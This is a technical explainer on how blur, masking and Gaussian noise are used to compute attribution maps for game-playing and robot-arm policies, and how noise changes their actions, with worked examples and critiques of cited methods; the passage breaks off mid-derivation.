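# How input noise affects attributions and actions in learned policies

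## What is an attribution for a policy, and where does noise come in?

A learned policy is a trained function that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an action. Some policies come from reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes. Others come from imitation learning, where a network learns to reproduce a human demonstrator's actions. Both methods usually produce a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why a robot reached for the wrong cup. An attribution method tries to answer the narrower question of which parts of the observation the action depended on.

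Many of these methods work by corrupting part of the image and running the policy again. Camera noise also corrupts images. Anyone who wants to rely on an attribution therefore needs to know whether it remains valid when the input is noisy, how quickly the policy's actions go wrong as the noise increases, and whether the corruption used to produce the attribution also makes correct actions wrong.

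### Policies in games and on robots

Much of the early work used Atari video games. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained networks to play games such as Pong and Breakout from the screen alone. At each step the network receives a greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels and outputs a probability for every joystick move the game allows. In a version of Pong with three moves, the probabilities could be 0.7 for up, 0.2 for down and 0.1 for staying put. These actions are discrete, meaning the policy picks one from a short list.

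A robot arm's actions are continuous rather than chosen from such a list. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated arm whose actions each consist of eight numbers, seven for the joint angles and one for opening or closing the gripper. A tiny change to one angle gives a different action, though quite possibly one that does the job just as well.

The policy behind that arm, π0.5, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes images from three cameras and a written instruction such as "close jar", and it outputs the joint angles directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) includes this direct output in its definition of a VLA model, so a system that takes in images and instructions but only chooses among ready-made skills does not qualify. Many VLA models also take in the robot's state, meaning the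 current position of its joints, and *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing such models, includes this state in its formal description of the input.

RT-2, from Google DeepMind, is a vision-language model that was trained first on images and text from the internet and then on robot data as well. That became the standard design, and OpenVLA is an open-source model built along similar lines. Its successors in the π0 family output a sequence of future actions at once, which they generate by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. Such a policy can therefore give two slightly different actions for the same image. To measure how a change to the image affects the action, an experimenter must hold the random start fixed or average over several runs. Otherwise, some of the measured effect will come from differences in the random start.

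### Changing the image and watching the action

An attribution map gives each part of the input a score for how much the action depends on that part. Other names for it are saliency map and sensitivity map, and it usually appears as a heat map over the image.

Perturbation-based attribution computes the map by experiment. Run the policy on the clean image x and record the output π(x). Change one region R to get an altered image x′, leave everything else alone, and run the policy again. The score of the region is the distance between the two outputs:

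score(R) = d( π(x), π(x′) )

We then restore the region and repeat with the next one until the scores cover the image. If blurring the ball in Pong lowers the probability of "up" from 0.7 to 0.4, while blurring an empty corner leaves it at 0.7, the ball gets a high score and the corner gets zero. For a robot arm, d is typically the squared difference between the two lists of joint angles.

Perturbation-based attribution only requires running the policy, so it works with any kind of model. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) consider this its main advantage in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. The alternative, gradient-based attribution, uses calculus to find how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. It takes little compute, but it needs access to the inside of the network, and the raw maps tend to look speckled.

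This recipe has two limits, even when it is carried out well. A high score means that the action changed, but the new action may be equally good. Also, the environment could often never produce the altered image. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) stress that blurring a patch of an Atari frame changes the pixels without changing the state of the game, and that the network's response to such an image may not be well-defined. The ball's score could therefore partly reflect how unusual the blur is, rather than just the ball's absence.

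### Noise, blur and masking on one row of pixels

How strange the altered image looks depends on what the experimenter puts into the region. Papers often mix up the names of the three common choices, so a numerical example helps to distinguish them. The example is a row of seven pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Six dark background pixels have a value of 0.20, and one bright pixel, the ball, has a value of 0.80.

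| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Masking: pixels 3 to 5 set to grey | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 pixel | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25, one draw | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Masking replaces the chosen pixels with a constant. This removes the ball completely but adds a grey bar with sharp edges, and a network may well react to the bar.

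Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that fall off in a bell curve. This turns the ball into a low hump of brightness. The blur involves no randomness, so it gives the same row every time, and the row's total brightness stays at 2.00. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off in choosing the blur's width: a slight blur adds almost nothing foreign to the image but removes little information, while a very wide one leaves nearly a single flat colour.

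Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. In this draw, the ball is still the brightest pixel by a small margin, but another draw would give a different row. Pixel 2 received −0.33, which would have taken it to −0.13. Brightness can't be negative, so the value is set to 0.00, which is called clipping.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, put all three into one formula. A mask m assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1 to set where the image changes, and a separate choice determines what goes in: an average colour, random noise, or a blurred copy. "Noise" here means something different from the noise in the table. Where m is 0, a random value replaces the pixel, so nothing of the ball remains, whereas the table's noise is added to the image, so the ball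 is still present but obscured.

The word "noise" sometimes covers blur as well. Huber and his co-authors call the method of Greydanus and colleagues "Noise Sensitivity" and say it "adds noise to the state" by applying a Gaussian blur, although blurring adds no noise. "Gaussian" is also ambiguous, because it describes the shape of the weights in a blur but the distribution of the random values in noise. A results table in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) has a column headed just "Gaussian", which apparently means blur, judging by the neighbouring text. *StableVLA* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur separate rows. The distinction matters because a policy that copes with one may not cope with the other.

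### Noise strength and pixel scale

The strength of Gaussian noise is its standard deviation, σ. About two thirds of the random values fall between −σ and +σ. The effect of a given σ depends on the pixel scale. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while networks often receive the same values divided by 255. Noise with σ = 0.25 is a heavy disturbance on the scale from 0 to 1, where it equals about 64 grey levels, but it is invisible on the scale from 0 to 255, where it equals a quarter of one grey level.

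Papers express the size of the noise in different ways. *RobustVLA* (2025) gives its observation noise as 8/255, which is eight grey levels, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) divides σ by the range between the brightest and darkest values and gives the result as a percentage, such as 10% or 20%, which doesn't depend on the scale used.

The variance, σ², is also easy to mistake for σ, because the usual notation N(0, v) lists the variance. Noise written as N(0, 0.25) therefore has σ = 0.5, or about 128 grey levels, which is twice as strong as noise with σ = 0.25. On the table's dark background, which has a value of 0.20, noise with σ = 0.25 turns about 21% of pixels pure black. Noise with σ = 0.5 turns about 34% pure black and another 5% pure white.

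At least one relevant paper has inconsistent notation for variance and standard deviation. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues set the standard deviation to 0.25 on images scaled from 0 to 1. Their appendix writes the noise as N(0, 0.25), which read literally means a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but a sentence later it gives σ = 0.25 again. They probably used a standard deviation of 0.25, since they state it twice.

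The same appendix also equates this σ with the σ of the blur in the paper's attribution method, but equal values do not make the noise and the blur equally strong. The σ of the noise is an amount of brightness, while the σ of the blur is a distance in the image, normally counted in pixels. Greydanus and his co-authors use 3 in their Atari work, and Fong and Vedaldi use up to 10. If 0.25 were a blur width in pixels, each neighbour would get a weight of about 0.0003, and the ball in the table would still be at 0.80.

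### Three roles for noise

Noise can be used to produce an attribution. The experimenter adds noise to one region of the input to destroy the information there, then scores the region by how much the action changes. If noise never changed a policy's action, every region would score zero, and the map wouldn't show what the policy relies on.

Noise can also be a disturbance already in the input, caused by a dim room or a cheap sensor, or added by an experimenter to imitate such conditions. In this case, a change in the action is a failure, or at least a warning. Robustness tests such as those in *StableVLA* treat noise this way. The disturbance need not be in the image. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for VLA models, includes noise on the robot's joint readings and on the measured pose of its end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm. Pixel scales don't apply to this noise, since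 joint readings are angles and positions are lengths.

Finally, people add noise on purpose in order to average it away. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradient of an image classifier can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a human and that the classifier labels correctly in both cases. A map from a single image therefore contains a good deal of accident. Their remedy is to make n noisy copies of the image, compute a map M for each, and take the mean:

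M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that 10% to 20% noise worked well and that the attribution maps hardly changed beyond about 50 noisy copies of the image. These results were judged by eye on image classifiers, so they show that the maps look cleaner but do not establish that they are more accurate.

A single experiment can perturb the input both as a probe and as a disturbance. Zhang and his co-authors use blur as the probe that produces their maps. They then add Gaussian noise as the disturbance, only in nuisance regions (parts of the image with no bearing on the task, such as a wall), and check whether the map and the action change.

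### Why a policy is harder than a classifier

Most of these tools come from image classification, where misclassifying one image doesn't change the next. A policy's action, however, changes its next observation. If a robot arm moves two centimetres too far to the left, its camera takes the next image from the wrong place. The policy then has to choose its next action from that image, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Atrey and colleagues draw the same contrast for game-playing agents, whose actions can interact over long periods.

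A classifier with a 1% error rate gets 99 images in 100 right, but a policy that must make 100 decisions in a row, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each, finishes the task only about 37% of the time. Real policies can often recover from errors, because the next image also shows that a robot arm is off course, so their success rate could be much higher. It could also be lower if each error makes the next one more likely, so the size of a single error isn't enough to predict it.

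Noise in one frame can also affect later actions. The arm in *Embodied Interpretability* carries out 20 actions per second but runs its policy only once every eight actions, so any effect of a noisy image on the output lasts for 0.4 seconds before a new image can correct it. The Atari agents have a memory of earlier frames, and noise can remain there after it has gone from the screen. An agent's choice of action may also depend on a reward many steps away that nothing in the current frame indicates. Huber and colleagues give this as a reason attribution maps are harder to check for agents than for classifiers.

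An experimenter can avoid the feedback by testing on recorded observations. The experimenter shows the policy a stored image, perturbs it, compares the two actions, and moves on to the next stored image whatever the policy did. Zhang and his co-authors compute their attributions this way to keep "compounding errors from trajectory divergence" out of the scores. This isolates the effect of one perturbed image on one action, but it doesn't show whether the arm would still have closed the jar.

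## How do attribution methods use blur, masks and noise to probe a policy?

Perturbation methods differ in what they put into the altered region, how they choose the region, and how they compute the score. A poor scoring formula can give a high score to something the policy ignores.

### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus and colleagues blend a blurred patch into the Atari frame. Let I be the frame, A(I) the same frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels, and M(i, j) a soft mask centred on the pixel at position (i, j). The altered frame is

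Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If its peak is 1, it falls to about 0.6 five pixels from the centre and to 0.14 ten pixels away. The blur therefore fades out gradually and avoids the sharp edges of a grey square, which, the paper warns, might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant.

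The score uses the network's logits, the raw numbers u that the softmax function converts into a probability for each move:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖ u(I) − u(Φ(I, i, j)) ‖²

This is half the sum of the squared changes over all the moves. The procedure repeats the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs for an 80 × 80 pixel frame. It then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the screen. The same network also estimates the future reward, V, and half the squared change in V gives a separate map of which parts of the frame affect that estimate.

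The maps from Pong were surprising because, as the ball approached, the agent's logits depended on little besides its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. They may well be right, but the method blurs only the current frame. The agent has a memory and received every earlier frame unblurred, so it could have tracked the ball from memory even though the map showed no dependence on it.

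The formula also counts changes shared by all the logits, which don't affect the policy because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a blur raises all three logits in Pong by 1. The probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, yet the score is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. A blur elsewhere that lowers only the logit for "up" by 1.25 cuts the probability of "up" from 0.7 to 0.4, but scores 0.78, about half as much. Huber and colleagues found signs of this problem in practice. Maps made with the formula depended unusually little on the network's output layer, and scoring only the chosen move largely fixed this.

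### Solid patches and random values

Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. It slides a square patch of one colour across the image and records how far the output for the chosen action falls. Huber and colleagues apply it to agents that output a Q-value for each action, meaning an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. With q for the Q-value of the action chosen on the clean frame I, and I′ for the frame with the patch, the score of the patch is

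S = q(I) − q(I′)

Unlike a squared change, this score has a sign. It is negative when covering a region makes the chosen action look better.

Most Atari backgrounds are nearly black, so a black patch deletes an object fairly cleanly, which it wouldn't do on a photograph. A smaller patch gives a more detailed attribution map but takes longer to compute. On frames of 84 by 84 pixels, Huber and colleagues needed about 11 seconds per map with a one-pixel patch and 2.8 seconds with a two-by-two patch.

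Noise can also serve as the probe, but it measures something else. Take a linear policy with a weight wᵢ on each pixel, and add independent noise of standard deviation σ to the pixels in a region R. The action changes by the sum of wᵢεᵢ over the region, and the expected squared change is

E[change²] = σ² · Σ wᵢ², summed over the pixels in R

The brightness of the pixels doesn't appear in this expression, so the region where the ball usually is would score the same with or without the ball in it. Noise measures how steeply the output responds to a region, much as a gradient does. For a neural network, this holds only when the noise is weak. The score from blurring, by contrast, depends on what the image contains. Blurring a plain stretch of wall leaves it unchanged, so the wall scores zero even if the policy relies on its colour.

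Because of this link to gradients, attribution methods mostly use noise through SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) apply it to game agents with 20 copies and σ = 0.1, which is about 26 grey levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1. They also use the blur and soft mask of Greydanus and colleagues. With both methods, they measure the effect on the network's last hidden layer instead of its action. The output layer may ignore a change there, so these maps show what the network represents and not necessarily what it acts on. In a custom version of Pong, more than 60% of the total attribution score fell on the background with either method.

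### Scoring only the chosen action

Using the Q-value of the chosen action doesn't fully solve the problem of shared changes. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it sharply lowers the Q-value of the bishop move because White is worse off without a queen whatever it plays. A score based on that drop therefore marks the queen as important. A score over all moves makes a different error. It marks a black pawn as important because removing the pawn makes another bishop move attractive, even though the value of the chosen move doesn't change.

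Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), looks at how the chosen action compares with the alternatives. Write s for the original state, s′ for the altered one and â for the chosen action. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and the method takes the drop in the share of the chosen action:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

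If an alteration lowers all Q-values equally, the shares stay put and Δp is zero. That deals with the queen.

For the pawn, the method leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the rest. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D between the shares after and before the alteration. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. A large D means that the alteration reshuffled the other actions. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

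K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its inputs is low. In the Pong example, treating the logits as Q-values, the blur that raised all three logits by 1 now scores 0. The blur that cut "up" from 0.7 to 0.4 and kept the other two moves in proportion has Δp = 0.3 and K = 1, so it scores 0.46. If the probabilities had instead gone to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, D would be 0.53, K would be 0.65 and the score would be 0.41. Changing the proportions of the other moves therefore lowers the score only slightly unless the change is drastic. Anyone implementing SARFA should take the formula from the original paper, because the appendix by Huber and colleagues sets K equal to the divergence, which would give a score of 0 to exactly those regions that affect only the chosen action.

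Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players with fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map. The other two kinds of map lowered the score, to 41% with Greydanus and colleagues' formula and 25% with the plain drop in Q-value. The experiment shows which maps are good hints for people. It is weaker evidence about what Stockfish's choice depended on, because a map could show exactly what the program relied on and still confuse a human player.

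SARFA needs a list of actions to compare. A robot arm's actions are continuous, so methods for vision-language-action models go back to measuring the distance between two actions.

### Random masks

Changing one region at a time can miss information that appears in more than one place. Suppose three cameras all show the jar that a robot should close. If the policy can find the jar from any one of them, blurring it in one view doesn't change the policy's output, so the jar scores zero in every view.

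*RISE* (2018), short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, avoids this by hiding many regions at once. The method draws a coarse grid of cells, keeps each cell with probability p, and enlarges the grid into a smooth mask the size of the image. It multiplies the image by the mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and runs the model. After N masks, the score of a pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1/(pN) · Σₖ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(λ)

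where f is the output under study, such as a classifier's confidence or a Q-value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that puts many such methods into one framework, gives a simpler reading. Apart from the smoothing of the mask, the score is the average output over the masks that kept the pixel.

That average isn't zero for a pixel with no effect. For example, an output might be the sum of three parts, worth 2, 1 and 0, each of which vanishes when the mask hides it. With p = 0.3, the expected scores are 2.3, 1.6 and 0.9. The third part contributes nothing but still gets 0.9, because the other two are sometimes visible at the same time. The harm is small in this example, because subtracting 0.9 from each score leaves 1.4, 0.7 and 0, which are in the right proportion.

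### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues adapted RISE to robot policies as the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). ISS scores the hidden cells instead of the visible ones, using the change in the action instead of the raw output. The computation for one moment in a recorded episode goes as follows.

1. Run the policy on the clean camera images V and store the action a*. Make a blurred copy of the images, V_blur.
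2. Draw a mask m on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is 1 (keep) with probability p and 0 (blur) otherwise. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image.
3. Mix the two versions: Ṽ = V ⊙ m + V_blur ⊙ (1 − m).
4. Run the policy on Ṽ and compute the squared change in the action, δ = ‖π(Ṽ) − a*‖².
5. Add δ to the running total of every cell that the mask blurred.
6. After N masks, divide each total by N(1 − p), the number of times a cell should have been blurred on average.

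The score of cell i is then

ISSᵢ = 1/(N(1 − p)) · Σₖ (1 − mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) · δₖ

Zhang and colleagues use N = 100 and p = 0.3 because these values disturbed the action least in a test of several settings. For video, the algorithm computes a map only every few frames and interpolates the maps in between.

Their paper calls p a "keep probability" in the algorithm but a "mask ratio" in the table of results for different settings. With p = 0.3, a typical mask blurs 34 of the 49 cells under the first meaning and 15 under the second. The first is more likely, because the mathematical appendix uses it throughout and the denominator N(1 − p) makes sense only that way. If the code blurred 30% of the cells and still divided by 70, all scores would shrink by the same factor and their order would not change. Huber and colleagues' account of RISE has the same inconsistency, since the formula uses p as the chance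 of keeping a cell and the list of settings uses it as the chance of occluding one.

There is a similar mismatch over the reference action. The appendix describes δ as the distance from the "ground truth" action, but the algorithm measures the distance from the policy's own action on the clean input. Under the algorithm's definition, ISS measures change rather than error, so a blur that corrected a bad action would raise the score just as much as one that spoiled a good action.

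A larger gap separates the algorithm from the formal definition of ISS. The definition replaces a single token, one of the small patches into which the model divides its input, with an average token, and leaves everything else alone. It then takes the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after. Zhang and colleagues justify the squared change by assuming that the policy's output is a Gaussian with a fixed spread σₐ around a mean action μ. The divergence is then

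KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / (2σₐ²)

so the two measures differ only by a constant factor. The assumption is a stretch for π0.5, whose random start could in principle lead to two quite different actions for one image. The paper accepts this limit and restricts its argument to tasks with one dominant course of action.

The Gaussian assumption doesn't remove the other difference between the definition and the algorithm. The definition keeps the rest of the image sharp, while the algorithm blurs about 70% of it. They therefore give different quantities, and drawing more masks won't make them converge.

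### A feature with no effect still scores

A small example shows how different they are. A linear policy takes three features as input and outputs a single number as its action. Blurring feature 1 moves the action by 2, blurring feature 2 moves it by 1, and blurring feature 3 has no effect. Each feature is blurred independently with probability 0.7.

When feature 1 is blurred, there is a 70% chance that feature 2 is also blurred, and the action moves by 3. Otherwise, the action moves by 2. The expected squared change is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5. For feature 2, the same reasoning gives 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6. Blurring feature 3 does not itself change the action, so its score is the average squared change from blurring the other two features, 0.49 × 9 + 0.21 × 4 + 0.21 × 1 = 5.46.

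| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change when blurred alone | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected ISS | 7.5 | 6.6 | 5.46 |
| Expected squared change when kept | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.46 |
| ISS minus the row above | 6.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

Feature 3 has no effect but gets 73% of the top score, because every blurred feature receives full credit for a change that other features may have caused. The size of this undeserved score depends on p. If each feature were blurred with probability 0.3, the expected scores would be 5.5, 3.4 and 1.86, and feature 3 would get 34% of the top score. With a very small chance of blurring, the scores approach 4, 1 and 0, but the estimate needs far more masks because most of them blur almost nothing.

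Subtracting the expected change when the feature is kept removes the floor. The scores become 6.8, 3.8 and 0, in the same order as before. The order doesn't change because, for independent cells, this is equivalent to subtracting the overall average change from every score and dividing by p, which can't alter a ranking. Zhang and colleagues make essentially this point when they argue that ISS needs no centring if it is used only for ranking. Their text describes ISS as a rise over a baseline, although neither the estimator nor the algorithm subtracts one.

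The floor does matter when someone uses the sizes of the scores. In the example, feature 3 has no effect but gets 28% of the total score. If it were the wall behind the robot, a reader who added up the scores would conclude that the policy relies substantially on the wall. A floor that all cells share also makes any two maps look more alike, which affects tests of how stable ISS is under noise.

Even the ranking can be wrong when effects cancel. If blurring feature 2 moves the action by −1 instead of 1, the expected scores become 1.9 for feature 1, 1.0 for feature 2 and 1.54 for feature 3, so feature 3, which has no effect, outranks feature 2, which has one. This happens because feature 1 is usually blurred too, and then blurring feature 2 pulls the action back towards its clean value. After the subtraction, the scores are 1.2, −1.8 and 0. The order is the same, but the minus sign at least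 shows that feature 2 has an effect. Since an arm's joints can turn either way, there's no reason to expect such cancellation to be rare in robot policies, though how often it reorders a real map would have to be measured.

### Does the fixed denominator help?

In step 6, ISS divides by N(1 − p), the expected number of times a cell is blurred. A ratio estimator would instead divide by the actual number. Zhang and colleagues reject that option, arguing that ratio estimators are biased in small samples, vary more, and become unstable when the count is low or zero.

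A simple test is to suppose that every mask changes the action by the same amount c, so that no cell matters more than any other. A correct map would be flat. With N = 100 and p = 0.3, the denominator is 70. A cell that chance blurred 77 times scores 77c/70 = 1.10c, and one that chance blurred 63 times scores 0.90c. The standard deviation across cells is

c · √( p / (N(1 − p)) ) ≈ 0.065c

Among 49 cells, the highest will typically be around 15% above c and the lowest around 15% below. The heat map would show bright and dark spots that reflect only how often each cell was drawn. The ratio estimator gives 77c/77 = c and 63c/63 = c, so its map is flat and has no error.

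The other objections don't hold up well either. Once a cell has been blurred at least once, the average change over those masks has the right expected value, however many of them there were. It fails only when the cell was never blurred, and with these settings the chance of that is 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10⁵³. (At pixels between two cells, the enlarged mask takes fractional values, and there the ratio would have a slight bias that shrinks as N grows.) As for variance, write Ψ for the true expected score of a cell and v for the variance of δ over the masks that blur it. The variance of the two estimates is

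fixed denominator: (v + pΨ²) / (N(1 − p))

ratio: approximately v / (N(1 − p))

The fixed denominator is unbiased, as the paper proves, but it is noisier than the ratio it was meant to improve on because it adds a term that grows with the score, including the floor. For feature 3 in the original example, the standard deviation after 100 masks is 0.57 with the fixed denominator and 0.44 with the ratio.

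The program could deal with both this and the floor by subtracting the average δ over all masks from each δ, then crediting the difference to the cells. If every mask had the same effect, all scores would then be exactly zero, and a feature with no effect would have an expected score of zero. This requires no extra runs of the policy.

### What a map costs

On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, a single run of π0.5 takes 0.079 seconds, and an ISS map with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. The map's computing time is proportional to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to about 10.4 seconds for 200, and does not depend on p. The arm calls its policy every 0.4 seconds, so it would make about 13 decisions in the time needed to compute one 100-mask map, which makes ISS a tool for studying recorded episodes.

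The paper defends the running time by comparing it with changing every token separately. Three camera views of 16 by 16 tokens would need 768 runs, or roughly 40 seconds at the same speed. But ISS draws its masks on a 7 by 7 grid, so its maps are much coarser. Blurring each of those cells separately would take 147 runs across the three views, or about 7.6 seconds, and would produce no floor and no sampling error. The better argument for random masks is that they can detect the jar, which appears in all three cameras and would be missed by blurring single cells. If the masks treat the views independently, about 34% of them blur all three cells showing the jar, and the action then changes.

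Other work from 2026 changes how the regions are chosen or how distance between actions is measured. *VLA-Trace* (2026) replaces the grid with regions defined by meaning, such as the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background. It edits the corresponding region in every camera view, which also handles the jar, but someone has to outline the objects first. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies ISS to models that steer a moving agent by written instructions. These models' actions are steps and turns, so the distance between two actions needs a factor λ that sets how much a turn counts relative to a step forward. If λ gives turns more weight, the map will favour whatever the model uses for steering.

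*ActGaze* (2026) uses the measured effect of such interventions as a training signal to teach a robot policy where to look. Errors in the attribution map, which normally mislead only the person reading it, therefore become part of what the policy learns.

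## How is the effect of noise on a policy's actions measured?

A robustness test, like an attribution, needs a measure of how much an action changes, and it must also show whether the change did any harm. Researchers mostly use five measures. Agreement, action MSE and KL divergence compare actions at a single moment, while total reward and task success rate measure performance over a whole episode.

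### Comparing two actions

Agreement is the share of states in which the policy chooses the same action with and without noise. It is easy to read, but it leaves out every change that stops short of a flip and counts all flips alike. KL divergence, which SARFA uses to compare moves, does register the smaller changes. With clean probabilities p(a) and noisy probabilities p′(a), it is

KL = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / p′(a) )

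Two invented Pong frames show how far the two measures can disagree.

| | Clean (up, down, stay) | With noise | Same choice? | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Yes | 0.19 |
| Frame B | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.30 | No | 0.001 |

In frame A, noise removes most of the preference for "up", yet agreement is perfect. In frame B, the choice flips although the probabilities barely change. KL divergence more sensibly ranks the change in frame A as larger, but it can't show whether the policy shifted towards a better or worse move. It also requires action probabilities, which π0.5 doesn't output because it produces actions by flow matching, refining random numbers step by step.

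Noise can flip many of a planner's choices with little change in their overall physical effect, as *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies world models, networks that predict what an action would do to a scene so that a planner can choose among candidate actions. In 100 simulator states, the same 12 candidate action sequences were scored with and without noise of σ = 0.05 on the current image. (The scale is presumably 0 to 1, since 0.05 of a grey level would vanish in rounding.) On a task called TwoRoom, the baseline model's top candidate stayed the same in only 58% of the tests. But its regret, the relative shortfall between the physical effect of the chosen candidate and that of the candidate that changes the physical state most, was 0.162 with noise and 0.152 without. Either most flips were between candidates with similar physical effects, or flips to better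 and worse candidates cancelled out. Since regret measures only the size of the physical change, low regret doesn't guarantee success at the task.

Agreement is useless for continuous actions because almost any noise changes them a little. Action MSE averages the squared change over the components of the action, then over time steps and states. The result depends heavily on units. Suppose noise changes one joint angle in an eight-number robot action by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. The mean squared change is 0.1²/8 = 0.00125. If noise instead flips the gripper command from 0 to 1, the mean squared change is 1/8 = 0.125, a hundred times as much. Yet the 6-degree change might make the arm miss a jar it is reaching for, while briefly closing the gripper in empty air does no damage.

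Averaging also hides how the changes are distributed. A change of 0.1 in every state gives the same MSE as a change of 1 in one state out of a hundred and none in the others, although only the second policy is likely to drop an object. The result also depends on which states are tested. For their noise test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the full images, kept the 5% of episodes with the lowest action MSE, and then measured the effect of noise in nuisance regions on those episodes. Their figures therefore cover only the 200 or so episodes in which full-image noise changed the policy's actions least.

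### How far noise moves a linear policy

For a linear policy, the expected change has an exact formula. Let the action be a = Wx, where x is the list of pixel values and each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one component of the action. Independent noise ε of strength σ turns the action into W(x + ε), so the change is Wε whatever the image shows. The expected square of component i is

E[(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ εⱼ)²] = Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ E[εⱼ εₖ]

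Because the noise values are independent with mean zero, E[εⱼ εₖ] is σ² when j = k and zero otherwise. Only the squared weights survive, and adding up the components gives

E‖Wε‖² = σ² · Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Suppose a policy has three input pixels and two action components, with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0.3, 0.4). The squared weights add up to 0.55. Noise of σ = 0.1 gives an expected squared change of 0.0055, and σ = 0.2 gives 0.022, so doubling the noise quadruples the change. Dividing by the number of action components gives MSEs of 0.00275 and 0.011.

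The formula also shows why a policy can be robust to Gaussian noise but still sensitive to other input changes. A policy that reads brightness from a single pixel with a weight of 1 has a sum of squared weights of 1. One that averages 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, has a sum of 0.01. Noise of σ = 0.25 moves the single-pixel policy's action by 0.25 and the averaging policy's by only 0.025. But if a lamp brightens every pixel by 0.25, both actions move by 0.25, because a shared shift doesn't average out.

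Clipping produces a shared shift of this kind. With noise of σ = 0.25, clipping raises the average brightness of a dark background from 0.20 to 0.23. For the policy that averages 100 pixels, this shift of 0.03 is larger than the random part of the change, which is about 0.02 after clipping.

A neural network isn't linear, but for weak noise the formula holds approximately at a given image if one replaces W with the network's slopes at that image. Strong noise moves the input to where the slopes are different, so one can only measure its effect by experiment.

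### When noise flips a choice

With discrete actions, a change matters only if it overturns the ranking. Let two actions have scores w₁·x and w₂·x, and let the first lead by a margin m. Noise changes the margin to

m + (w₁ − w₂)·ε

By the same reasoning as before, the added term is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w₁ − w₂‖. The choice flips when the new margin is negative, which happens with probability

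P(flip) = Φ( −m / (σ‖w₁ − w₂‖) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If w₁ = (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) and w₂ = (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), the difference w₁ − w₂ is (0.6, −0.8, 0), which has length 1. Noise on the third pixel can't flip the choice because it changes both scores equally. An image whose first two pixels are 0.6 and 0.2 has a margin of 0.2, and one with 0.3 and 0.2 has a margin of 0.02. The results below ignore clipping.

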